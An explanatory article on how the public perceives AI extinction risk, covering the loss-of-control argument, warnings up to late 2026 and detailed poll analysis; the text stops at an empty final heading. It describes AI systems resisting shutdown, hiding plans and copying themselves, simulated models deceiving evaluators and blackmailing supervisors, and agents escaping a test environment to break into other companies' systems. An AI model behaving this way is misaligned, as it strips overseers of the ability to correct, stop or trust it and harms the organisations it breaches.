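# Public perception of AI risk and the communication of fears about superintelligence

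## What are people being warned about, and by whom?

Pollsters, psychologists and communication scholars study what people outside the AI industry believe about the dangers of AI, and how news, fiction, scientists and companies shape those beliefs. Much of their recent work concerns the fear that a future AI system could kill everyone or take control of the future from humans. For most of the twentieth century, mainly novelists and a few mathematicians voiced this fear. By 2023, the heads of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems were signing public warnings about it. In polls from September 2026, most Americans saw at least some risk that AI could destroy humanity, though far fewer mentioned AI when asked an open-ended question about what might end the human species.

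### The dangers and their names

*Superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, still described it as a future technology in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November 2026 by its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. But President Trump now says "super intelligence" where most people say "artificial intelligence", so an American in late 2026 may have heard the term used for the chatbot on their phone.

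An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be such a loss, even though people would still be alive.

*Loss of control* means that an AI system pursues its own aims and people can no longer correct or stop it. For example, a system that runs a company's network might copy itself elsewhere when staff try to shut it down, and keep working toward a target they have cancelled. *Misuse* is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, for example when a terrorist group gets a chatbot's help in making a virus. *Immediate harms* are those AI already causes or could soon cause, including misinformation, job loss and bias, such as a hiring program that marks down women's applications.

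These terms overlap because they classify dangers by different criteria. "Existential" describes how bad the outcome is, "misuse" and "loss of control" describe how it comes about, and "immediate" describes when. The terrorists with their virus would be a case of misuse, and also of existential risk if the virus were deadly enough. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes sudden catastrophe from an "accumulative" route, in which many smaller disruptions wear down a society until it fails. A person who tells a pollster that AI might destroy humanity could be thinking of any of these dangers.

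### The argument for loss of control

Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants a halt to work on superintelligence. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he summarized the argument by saying that the field is trying to build AI far smarter than all humans and that "we don't know how to do that safely".

1. Superintelligence is possible, and companies are trying to build it. No known law of physics reserves the highest intelligence for brains. A system that was good at AI research could also help to design its successor, which could design a better one, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. People might then have little time between a system they can follow and one they cannot.
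2. Developers do not write a system's aims line by line. They train it: a program adjusts billions of numerical settings until the system's answers score well. A high score shows that the behaviour was right in training. It leaves open what the system would do in a situation that training never covered.
3. Greater intelligence does not bring better aims with it. Philosophers call this claim the orthogonality thesis.
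4. Nearly any aim supplies a reason to avoid being switched off. A robot whose only task is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once somebody has pulled the plug, so a sufficiently clever coffee robot has a reason to protect the plug, with no fear of death involved. The same reasoning covers gathering money and computing power, and hiding a plan from people who would stop it.
5. If the aims of people and of a much more capable system conflict, the system probably prevails, and people do not get a second try. Humans dominate other animals through intelligence rather than strength, and the gorillas have no way to renegotiate.

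The best-known sceptic is Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He rejects step four, arguing that machines will have no drive for self-preservation unless engineers build one in. Defenders of the argument reply that having any goal at all produces this drive, even if nobody builds it in. TVW mentions controlled simulations in which models tried to deceive their evaluators or to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid a shutdown, though no one had programmed them to do so. Because researchers staged these emergencies, the results are weak evidence of how models behave elsewhere. They are even weaker evidence about step five, which nobody can test without a superintelligence.

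Other critics reject an earlier step of the argument or raise a separate objection. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, denies the first step; Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes her as writing that the danger lies in the people who own the software. LeCun likewise considers centralised control of AI, and so of what people get to read, a greater danger than machine takeover. Some sceptics add that talk of doomsday draws attention from immediate harms and could produce rules that suit large companies better than small ones. That last complaint could be correct even if all five steps were true.

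People who accept the argument often state a *p(doom)*, their probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, says 10 to 20%. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at one in four, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an Associated Press report. Scher cited a median of about 10% among AI researchers, from a survey by the research group AI Impacts. In the survey's 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, the median was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question described the outcome. Averaging these figures would be a mistake because "really badly" covers more than extinction, the time spans differ, and there is no record of past cases to check the estimates against.

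### The warnings up to 2025

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described the runaway self-improvement in step one. Neither called for action. Organised warnings began in January 2015 with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and dozens of AI researchers signed it. The signatories asked for research to make AI systems "do what we want them to do", and mentioned the possibility of losing control only in an attached paper on research priorities. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who signed, said the letter was meant to inform the public without being alarmist.

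Eight years later the tone had changed. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the same institute published a letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, whose signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short text might help. Hinton signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The statement proposes no action, which may be why people who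 disagreed about much else could sign it.

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers whose title states its thesis. A month later the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until most scientists agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories included five Nobel laureates. Over ten years, the request had changed from more research to a pause and then to a ban.

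### The warnings of 2026

Amodei published a 38-page essay at the start of 2026. He disliked what he called doomerism, with its overtones of religion and science fiction, but thought opinion had since swung too far toward optimism. He judged the world "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Employees followed with an open letter in July.

By then, people warning about AI could point to real incidents. Between May and July, AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions on a computer by themselves) escaped from an isolated OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face made the attack public in July. Later that month, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible and that it had understood this only afterwards. TVW describes more than one such breach of real companies by models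 under test. In a speech reported in Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, Senator Bernie Sanders said that Australia's prime minister had revealed in September that an OpenAI agent had entered the country's healthcare system.

In these incidents, AI systems well short of superintelligence escaped containment, and people recovered control. The incidents do not establish the five-step argument, but they gave the public a real example, which earlier warnings had lacked, of an AI system going where its makers did not want it to go.

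On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had about 24 million views two days later, when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it with similar warnings from other insiders. Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, rated the risk from existing models as low but put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

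Amodei then called for the industry to slow down, arguing that AI was advancing faster than researchers' ability to understand and control it. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes Altman's reply that "we need to pace the frontier". OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety. At the end of September the leading American companies signed an accord with the White House on voluntary safety measures.

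About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, found voluntary measures inadequate. On 13 October they called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. They also asked that laboratories initially keep new frontier models off outside networks. LeCun did not sign. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, he saw the incidents mainly as engineering failures.

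The next warning came from Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. On 22 November he wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had complained in August that AI developers' talk was "filled with doom". Wang was responding to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, with the help of the company's model Claude. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) noted that nobody had checked the proof at the time. The day before Wang's post, demonstrators in London had held a March Against AI Extinction.

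On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt the development of dangerous models. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest model to train the next one, and said Anthropic would delay pretraining a new model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* points out that Anthropic had gone public two weeks earlier. Hours after Amodei's request, Altman and Brockman published their essay, which proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, since even a system that shared human aims perfectly might be "beyond our control" if it were far enough beyond human understanding. Two days later Sanders, who wants a permanent ban, read out the experts' probabilities on the Senate floor.

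### How a warning reaches an audience

Communication researchers use the term *framing* for presenting a subject so that some of its features stand out and guide how the audience judges it. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safe option read "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it; when the same option read "400 people will die", 22% did. Frames in the AI debate are seldom equivalent in this way. Two reporters with the same facts can present an AI agent's escape as an early sign of losing control of AI or as sloppy engineering, and their audiences will come away with different ideas of who should fix it.

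*Salience* is how high an issue ranks among the problems a person has in mind, which can differ from how worried they say they are when asked. Someone may tell a pollster that they are very worried about human extinction from AI but rarely think about it otherwise. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw found that during the 1968 American presidential campaign, the issues undecided voters called important closely matched the ones the news had covered most. Their study was correlational, and editors may also choose stories their readers already care about, but it is the usual starting point for the idea that coverage influences which issues people think about more readily than it changes their opinions.

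The *deficit model* is the view that people doubt science because they lack knowledge, and that information will remove their doubts. British scientists relied on it heavily in the 1980s, and the sociologist Brian Wynne did much to discredit it. He studied sheep farmers in Cumbria after fallout from the Chernobyl reactor reached their hills in 1986. Government scientists told the farmers that restrictions on selling sheep would last about three weeks, but they lasted for years. The scientists had assumed the wrong kind of soil and ignored what the farmers knew about their land and animals. More information would not have removed the farmers' distrust, because it came from this experience.

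The model usually describes a public that is too frightened. People who warn of superintelligence tend to think the public is not frightened enough, but they often reason the same way, expecting that people would be alarmed if they understood the argument. LeCun's side can likewise assume that everyone would calm down if they understood the technology better.

Critics of the deficit model proposed a *dialogue model*, in which scientists and officials listen to the public as well as explain, early enough for what they hear to change a decision. A House of Lords committee gave the model official standing in Britain in 2000, after a decade in which the public had lost faith in official assurances about mad cow disease. The 2025 superintelligence statement partly follows this model, since its demand for "strong public buy-in" would give the public a veto. Altman and Brockman wrote that society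 must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they set out principles for the laboratories to follow and no procedure for putting the question to anyone else.

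## How many people fear that AI could destroy humanity?

Between a quarter and three-quarters of Americans say that AI might end humanity, depending largely on how pollsters word the question. In three polls from the autumn of 2026, about a third of respondents chose one of the stronger answers, such as "high risk" or "very concerned". When people have to name causes of extinction themselves, about a third now mention AI, up from 7% at the end of 2022.

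### Polls that name the danger

In a *prompted* question, the pollster names the danger and asks people to react to it. In October 2025, Yahoo and the polling company YouGov asked Americans how likely several predictions about AI were. According to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". The poll took place more than half a year before AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment, so the incidents of 2026 cannot have created the fear.

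A later survey by the magazine *The Argument* produced a figure about half as large. It polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The difference in wording is a more likely explanation for the gap than a change in opinion or in who was surveyed. Extinction means that everyone dies, whereas "destroy humanity" could also cover a ruined civilisation or a world that machines run. Fear is unlikely to have halved in eight months when the news gave people little reason to be less afraid. Registered voters differ somewhat from adults in general, but probably not by 26 points.

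The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation post. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Politico combined these three groups in its summary, which Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes: "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day".

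That sentence is less precise than the answers behind it. Someone who sees only a small risk still thinks that AI *could* destroy humanity, so the literal figure is probably higher than 63%. Many readers will take the sentence to mean that 63% expect AI to destroy humanity, but only 17% said anything close to that.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published the same week, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This is a fear of losing control of AI, but the harm could fall far short of extinction.

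The highest figure appeared on 30 September. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. (More of them worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting alone.)

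A poll two weeks later produced a different figure, again because the question was different. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 33% of respondents saw a "high risk" of human extinction when asked to judge several possible consequences of the growth of AI. That was the smallest share for any danger in the report. The share who saw a high risk was 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for many jobs disappearing, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% for greater economic inequality.

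### What the wording does

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement the interviewer presents, which researchers call *agreement bias* or acquiescence. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser demonstrated this in American experiments described in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, but about 57% of a second group agreed with the opposite statement, that social conditions are more to blame.

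The Yahoo statements were one-sided in the same way, except that people rated their likelihood instead of agreeing or disagreeing. Majorities accepted all four of the statements that Android Central lists. Besides the 53% who thought AI would destroy humanity, 64% thought it would be able to do any intellectual task a human can, 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control, and 60% that it would help to solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change. These results could come from people who consistently hold all four beliefs, since a very powerful technology might do much good before it did something terrible, or from people who answer "somewhat likely" to everything. To tell the two apart, a pollster would have to give half the sample a reversed statement, such as that humans will keep AI under control.

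The answer scale also matters. In the Politico poll, 26% called the risk moderate, which is an easy, noncommittal answer for people who have never thought about the subject. Without the moderate answers, the total falls from 63% to 37%, close to the 38% who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned and the 33% who saw a high risk in the ABC poll. The three polls questioned different people about slightly different things, so the match may be partly luck. Still, "about a third" would be a more defensible estimate than "most" for the share of Americans who hold a fairly strong version of this fear.

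The ABC figure could have been higher if the survey had asked only about extinction. People judge a risk partly by comparing it with the others listed, and extinction may seem remote next to hacking and job loss, which they have already read about in the news.

Being concerned about extinction is different from thinking it likely. A homeowner can think a fire very unlikely and still be concerned enough to buy insurance, because the loss would be so large. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 2% can truthfully say they are very concerned about it. The phrase "could potentially threaten" makes it even easier to say yes, because respondents need only be concerned about the possibility of a threat. Nearly all of the voters in Jain's 27% left AI out when naming their two most important issues, so people can evidently also call extinction likely without treating it as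 a pressing concern.

Surveys that ask for the percentage chance that AI will destroy humanity are hard to interpret because people are not used to giving probabilities for such events. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in 1999 that many people who answer "50%" mean that they have no idea. The average answer can therefore look alarming when a large part of the sample simply doesn't know.

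Most of these polls also leave out a time limit. Someone who thinks AI will end humanity in 800 years would count towards Politico's 63%, as would someone who expects it by 2030. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023, avoided this by asking separately about extinction within 10 years and within 50 years. Coxon's warning concerned the end of this decade, so a poll without a time limit is weak evidence of how many people share his view.

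### Asking without naming AI

An *unprompted* question asks respondents to name the dangers themselves. The best-known series of such surveys on AI comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that works to raise awareness of existential risks. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes the method. In each round, about 300 American adults list "three events, in order of probability" that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". The researchers count anyone who lists AI, at any rank, as aware of the risk. "Robots" and "computers" also count, but "technology" does not.

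| Round | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Summer 2026 | 34% |

The first question to ask about the last rise is whether chance could have produced it. If *n* people are drawn at random and a share *p* of them give some answer, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 24% of 300 people it is about 2.5 percentage points, and for 34% it is about 2.7. The standard error of the difference between the two rounds is the square root of the sum of their squares:

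√(2.5² + 2.7²) ≈ 3.7 points

The 10-point rise is 2.7 times its standard error. If nothing had changed, random samples would show a gap this wide less than 1% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the rise is about 3 to 17 points, so it is fairly clear that the share rose, but not by how much. The rise from 7% to 34% over the whole period is nearly nine standard errors, while the rise from 12% to 15% is small enough to be noise.

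The nonprofit also claims that growth is accelerating, though it calls this more speculative. The share grew by 9 points in the 20 months between April 2024 and December 2025, or 0.45 points a month. If about eight months separate the last two rounds, it has since grown by 1.25 points a month. With samples of 300, the difference between the two rates is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so one more round could easily make the apparent acceleration disappear.

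All of these calculations assume random samples, which these are not. The participants come from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and the researchers accept only fluent English speakers. Because every round uses the same website, any constant bias cancels out when rounds are compared. But the bias may have changed, because Prolific also recruits people to rate and correct the output of AI models, so its members may have become more familiar with AI than other people have. Existential Risk Observatory calls the method rough, says that some participants do not take the questions seriously, and does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself.

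Readers of the December 2025 round objected that someone may know all about the danger from AI and still think three other things are more likely to kill everyone. They also noted that naming a threat in the top three does not show how likely the person thinks it is. A member of the Existential Risk Observatory accepted both points but doubted that they mattered much, reasoning that very few people have three other serious worries about human extinction. The member added that the researchers had also tried asking for probabilities, and that many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as an existential risk. The trends from the two methods were usually similar.

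The defence of the trend is reasonable, but the claim about rival worries looks wrong. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 US citizens to choose up to three causes of human extinction from a list of eleven. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% an asteroid or meteor. Robots and AI came fifth, with 16%. People may not worry much about asteroids day to day, but when asked about causes of extinction, they choose several threats, including asteroids, more often than AI.

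### How 34%, 63% and 73% can all be right

A reader who sees that 34% of Americans name AI as a cause of extinction, that 63% see at least a moderate risk of it destroying humanity, and that 73% are concerned about it might conclude that two of the polls must be wrong. They can all describe the same public. Here is one way to divide a hundred imaginary people so that all three figures come out exactly:

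| People | Risk that AI destroys humanity | Concerned about human survival? | Names AI among three causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Moderate or higher | Yes | Yes |
| 29 | Moderate or higher | Yes | No |
| 10 | Low | Yes | No |
| 27 | Low, none or no opinion | No, or no opinion | No |

The first two rows total 63 people, and the first three total 73. The 29 people in the second row think AI is dangerous but don't list it when asked for three causes of extinction, either because they list nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic instead or because AI does not occur to them. The 10 in the third row think the risk is low but are still concerned, like a homeowner with fire insurance.

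Real people will not fall into these groups so neatly. Some of those who write "robots" in third place probably think human extinction is nearly impossible and just needed a third answer. Only a survey that asked the same respondents all three questions could show how much the groups overlap.

The YouGov list suggests that a lot of the gap between 34% and 73% comes from making people rank threats, and not only from whether the question mentions AI. People who can pick only three threats usually pick nuclear war, which leaves less room for AI. They don't have to make that choice when a pollster asks about AI alone. Everyone who saw YouGov's list was shown "robots / artificial intelligence", but only 16% chose it. That is about the same as the 15% who named AI unaided in April 2024, and less than the 24% who did so in December 2025. The comparison is rough, because the samples differ and a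 list also reminds people of other threats, such as solar flares and dying bees.

Differences between the parties show the same effect. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction from AI, compared with 24% of Republicans. A year earlier, Democrats were if anything less likely than Republicans to choose AI from YouGov's list (12% to 18%). Opinions may have changed during that year, but 56% of Democrats had also used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with only 12% of Republicans.

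The word "unprompted" can also mislead because the open question mentions human extinction, though not AI. Most people do not routinely think about extinction. Someone who names AI in reply has connected it with extinction, but may not often think about the danger.

### Has the fear grown?

In June 2018, years before ChatGPT, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults (*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, January 2019). They described a machine that could do almost all economically relevant work better than the typical human, and asked what its overall effect on humanity would be, with five possible answers from extremely good to extremely bad. Twelve percent chose the worst answer, which mentioned possible human extinction, and another 22% expected the effect to be bad on balance. Each person could give only one answer, so the 12% are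 people who thought catastrophe the most likely result. They would not include someone who expected a good outcome but saw a one-in-five chance of disaster.

Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported an Ipsos poll published in May 2023, when ChatGPT had already made AI a subject of daily news. The poll found that 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation, and more than two-thirds were concerned about its negative effects. Its question differed from those behind the 12% in 2018 and Politico's 63% in September 2026, so the figures are weak evidence that the fear grew fivefold after 2018 and then held steady for three years.

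Few polls have repeated the same question to the same kind of sample, which is necessary to measure change. YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, during the first excitement over ChatGPT, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was down to 37% in March 2025 but back up to 43% a few months later. During part of that time, the share of people who named AI without being prompted was rising slowly, so the idea that AI could end humanity may have kept spreading while people became less worried about it.

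Existential Risk Observatory suspects that the rogue AI agents of summer 2026, along with faster progress in AI, explain the jump to 34% in its survey. The timing fits, but there was no survey between December and the summer, so the rise might have begun before the first agent escaped. In September, 53% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little different from March. If both results are right, the events of 2026 made people more likely to connect AI with extinction but barely changed their expectations for daily life.

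### Who answers the polls, and who is more afraid

YouGov, like many other online pollsters, uses an *opt-in panel*, whose members volunteered to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. It weights the answers so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age, race, education and past votes. Weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured, such as an unusual interest in technology. Some members also click at random or answer as a joke. When the Pew Research Center tested such panels in 2022, 12% of respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

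Careless or joking answers from a few percent of respondents make little difference to a result of 63%, but they matter for small groups like the 17% who are "almost certain" that AI will destroy humanity. YouGov's list of extinction causes provides a rough check. A zombie apocalypse was picked by 3% of the sample and an alien invasion by 2%, so some respondents were joking or very pessimistic, but too few to account for the 16% who picked AI.

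Margins of error do not cover any of this. Public First's margin of 2.2 points is what the textbook formula gives for a random sample of 2,064 people, with no allowance for weighting. YouGov did allow for weighting, so its margin for 1,128 people is 3.8 points instead of the 2.9 given by that formula. The ABC poll has the soundest sample of the autumn polls conducted online. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, Ipsos questioned 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October 2026. They came from a panel that Ipsos recruits by probability sampling, inviting people at random instead of taking volunteers. The margin is 2 points for the full sample and 2.8 for questions put to only half of it.

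The clearest difference is between age groups. On the YouGov list, 21% of adults under 30 chose AI, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over. That gap is about 2.4 times its standard error after allowing for the weighting, so it is probably real. Younger people are also more negative about AI in general. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called it bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

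In the YouGov survey, 34% of adults under 30 said they understood a great deal about what AI is, compared with only 5% of the oldest group. By their own account, then, ignorance does not explain the young people's answers. They were the most likely to put AI among the causes of extinction, but four in five of them still left it out, so the results fit neither version of the deficit model well.

Women felt more negative about AI overall than men did, with 43% negative and 16% positive, while men split almost evenly, 35% to 34%. Yet similar shares of women (17%) and men (16%) picked AI as a likely cause of extinction. A poll of general feelings about AI will therefore find a gap between the sexes that may not appear when people are asked for the likeliest causes of extinction.

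Among people in households earning $100,000 or more, 21% chose AI, compared with 15% of those in households earning below $50,000, but the richer group had only 242 people and the difference could be due to chance. The older evidence on education concerns support for AI, not fear of extinction. Zhang and Dafoe found in 2018 that 57% of college graduates supported the development of AI, compared with 29% of people with no more than a high-school education. This does not show that graduates fear extinction less, since women viewed AI less favorably than men but were no more likely to pick it from the list.

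Party matters less here than on many subjects in American politics. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% of each group were almost certain.

Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that people who use AI a lot seem to worry about it less. The finding comes from Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears, conducted in spring 2026. It may not apply to fears of extinction, because the AI fears near the top of Chapman's ranking are about harm to the political process (third) and the economy (seventh). The reporter could not tell from the data whether using AI reassures people or whether optimists are more inclined to use it. Surveying the same people before and after they start using AI could help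 separate the two explanations.

### Other countries

Questions in international surveys are usually about AI's effects in general and seldom mention extinction. The widest early survey was the 2019 World Risk Poll, in which Gallup interviewed about 150,000 people in 142 countries for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. Gallup asked them whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. In an analysis for Oxford University, Lisa-Maria Neudert, Aleksi Knuutila and Philip Howard reported that 47% of people in North America expected mostly harm, compared with 11% in East Asia and 9% in China.

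The contrast was still there six years later, after the release of ChatGPT. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Half of respondents in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with 19% in India and 16% in South Korea, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

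These figures show that Americans are among the more worried people in the world about AI, but not whether they are also more afraid of human extinction. In the Yahoo poll, many people expected AI both to help cure diseases and to destroy humanity, so South Koreans could also be excited about the technology and see a serious danger in it.

Several things may explain the contrast in general attitudes. People in countries that grew rich quickly through technology have seen it improve their lives and may expect it to keep doing so. Cultures also differ in how often people choose middle or extreme answers in surveys. Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes, but this cannot explain the whole regional pattern, because South Koreans criticise their government freely and were still the least worried people in Pew's survey.

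## How do lay people picture the danger, and where does the picture come from?

When asked to choose, more Americans say they worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own. In its September 2026 survey, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Fifty-two percent chose humans, 33% chose AI agents, 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm.

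In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival. Even if they included all of the 33% who chose autonomous agents, the other 40 points must come from people who did not put agents first. So more than half of those concerned about survival either worry most about something other than loss of control or have no clear preference.

The question doesn't specify how bad the harm would be, and someone who found both prospects terrifying still had to pick one. Real cases also don't always fit one of the two answers. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, but people had set them a hacking test and failed to contain them, so a respondent could reasonably have blamed either the agents or the people.

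### In their own words

Open questions give more detail because respondents describe the danger in their own words. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57% of US adults rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Asked for their main reason, 27% of this group said that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less creative. This was the most common answer. Another 18% mentioned false or unreliable information, 17% mentioned concerns about people's ability to control AI, and 11% mentioned crime and other malicious uses.

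Pew Research Center's survey ranks control above nefarious use, the reverse of the Quinnipiac poll, but the difference seems to depend partly on how answers are categorized. The man Pew quotes under "control" worried that society would be too slow to regulate AI, which is a fear about governments at least as much as about machines. People also use AI to produce much false information, and if all of that category counts as misuse, misuse rises to 29%. Pew surveyed these 5,023 adults in June 2025, a year before the agents escaped, so control may well rank higher by now.

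Pew asked about society in general, and most people named things that could make life worse without ending it. The polling company Ipsos MORI got similar answers in small-group discussions that it ran for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and published in 2017. Participants heard about and discussed particular uses of machine learning, and they worried that it might harm them, replace them, make services less personal or restrict their choices. These answers partly reflect the examples they were given, since a discussion of self-driving cars and medical diagnosis is unlikely to produce much talk of extinction.

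Psychologists call the beliefs a person uses to explain how something works a *mental model*. In the early 1990s Ann Bostrom and colleagues interviewed Americans about climate change and found that many blamed the hole in the ozone layer. People with that model worry about a real problem but may support a remedy, such as giving up spray cans, that addresses a different one. Researchers have rarely interviewed people this way about AI catastrophe, so one has to infer the lay model from answers to other questions.

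Robots are clearly part of the picture. Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain for *"Scary Robots"* (2019). When asked what AI was, 42% gave a plausible definition and 25% said it meant robots. The Existential Risk Observatory's figures count "robots" as a mention of AI, so some of the respondents it counted may be picturing metal soldiers, whereas the argument AI risk researchers make requires only a program with an internet connection.

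Some people also think a machine must be conscious before it can be dangerous. In one survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up that asked a new sample for their reasons. Of those who disagreed, 8.8% wrote that AI would be under human control, and 5% that it could not cause harm because it was not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous. Since only about a quarter of Americans disagreed, that 5% is about one American in a hundred, though more may hold the belief without writing it down.

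People who expect AI to stay under control disagree with the argument's fourth or fifth step. The objection that AI would have to be sentient doesn't address the argument, because step four requires a goal but no feelings. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in 2014 that the worry was "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. The related belief that a more intelligent machine would also be kinder contradicts step three.

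Pictures of the danger differ among experts, not only between experts and the public. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for step four. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert said that people rule it out as impossible. Another thought the pressing danger was evil corporations rather than evil AI, and a third thought that people look for rogue AI and overlook slow harms, such as fake news that undermines a shared view of the world.

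The second and third of these answers are close to what the public told Quinnipiac and Pew. So someone who fears companies, criminals or gradual decline more than runaway machines may have heard the argument that people could lose control of AI and found it weak, or may never have heard it. Polls do not separate these two groups, which would react quite differently to an explanation of it.

How people picture the danger also affects what they would want done about it. Policing and restrictions on who may use the most capable models are the obvious remedies for a criminal with a chatbot, and switching the machine off is the obvious remedy for a hostile robot. These measures would not help much against a system that behaved well, hid its plans and had already copied itself elsewhere.

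### Dread and the unknown

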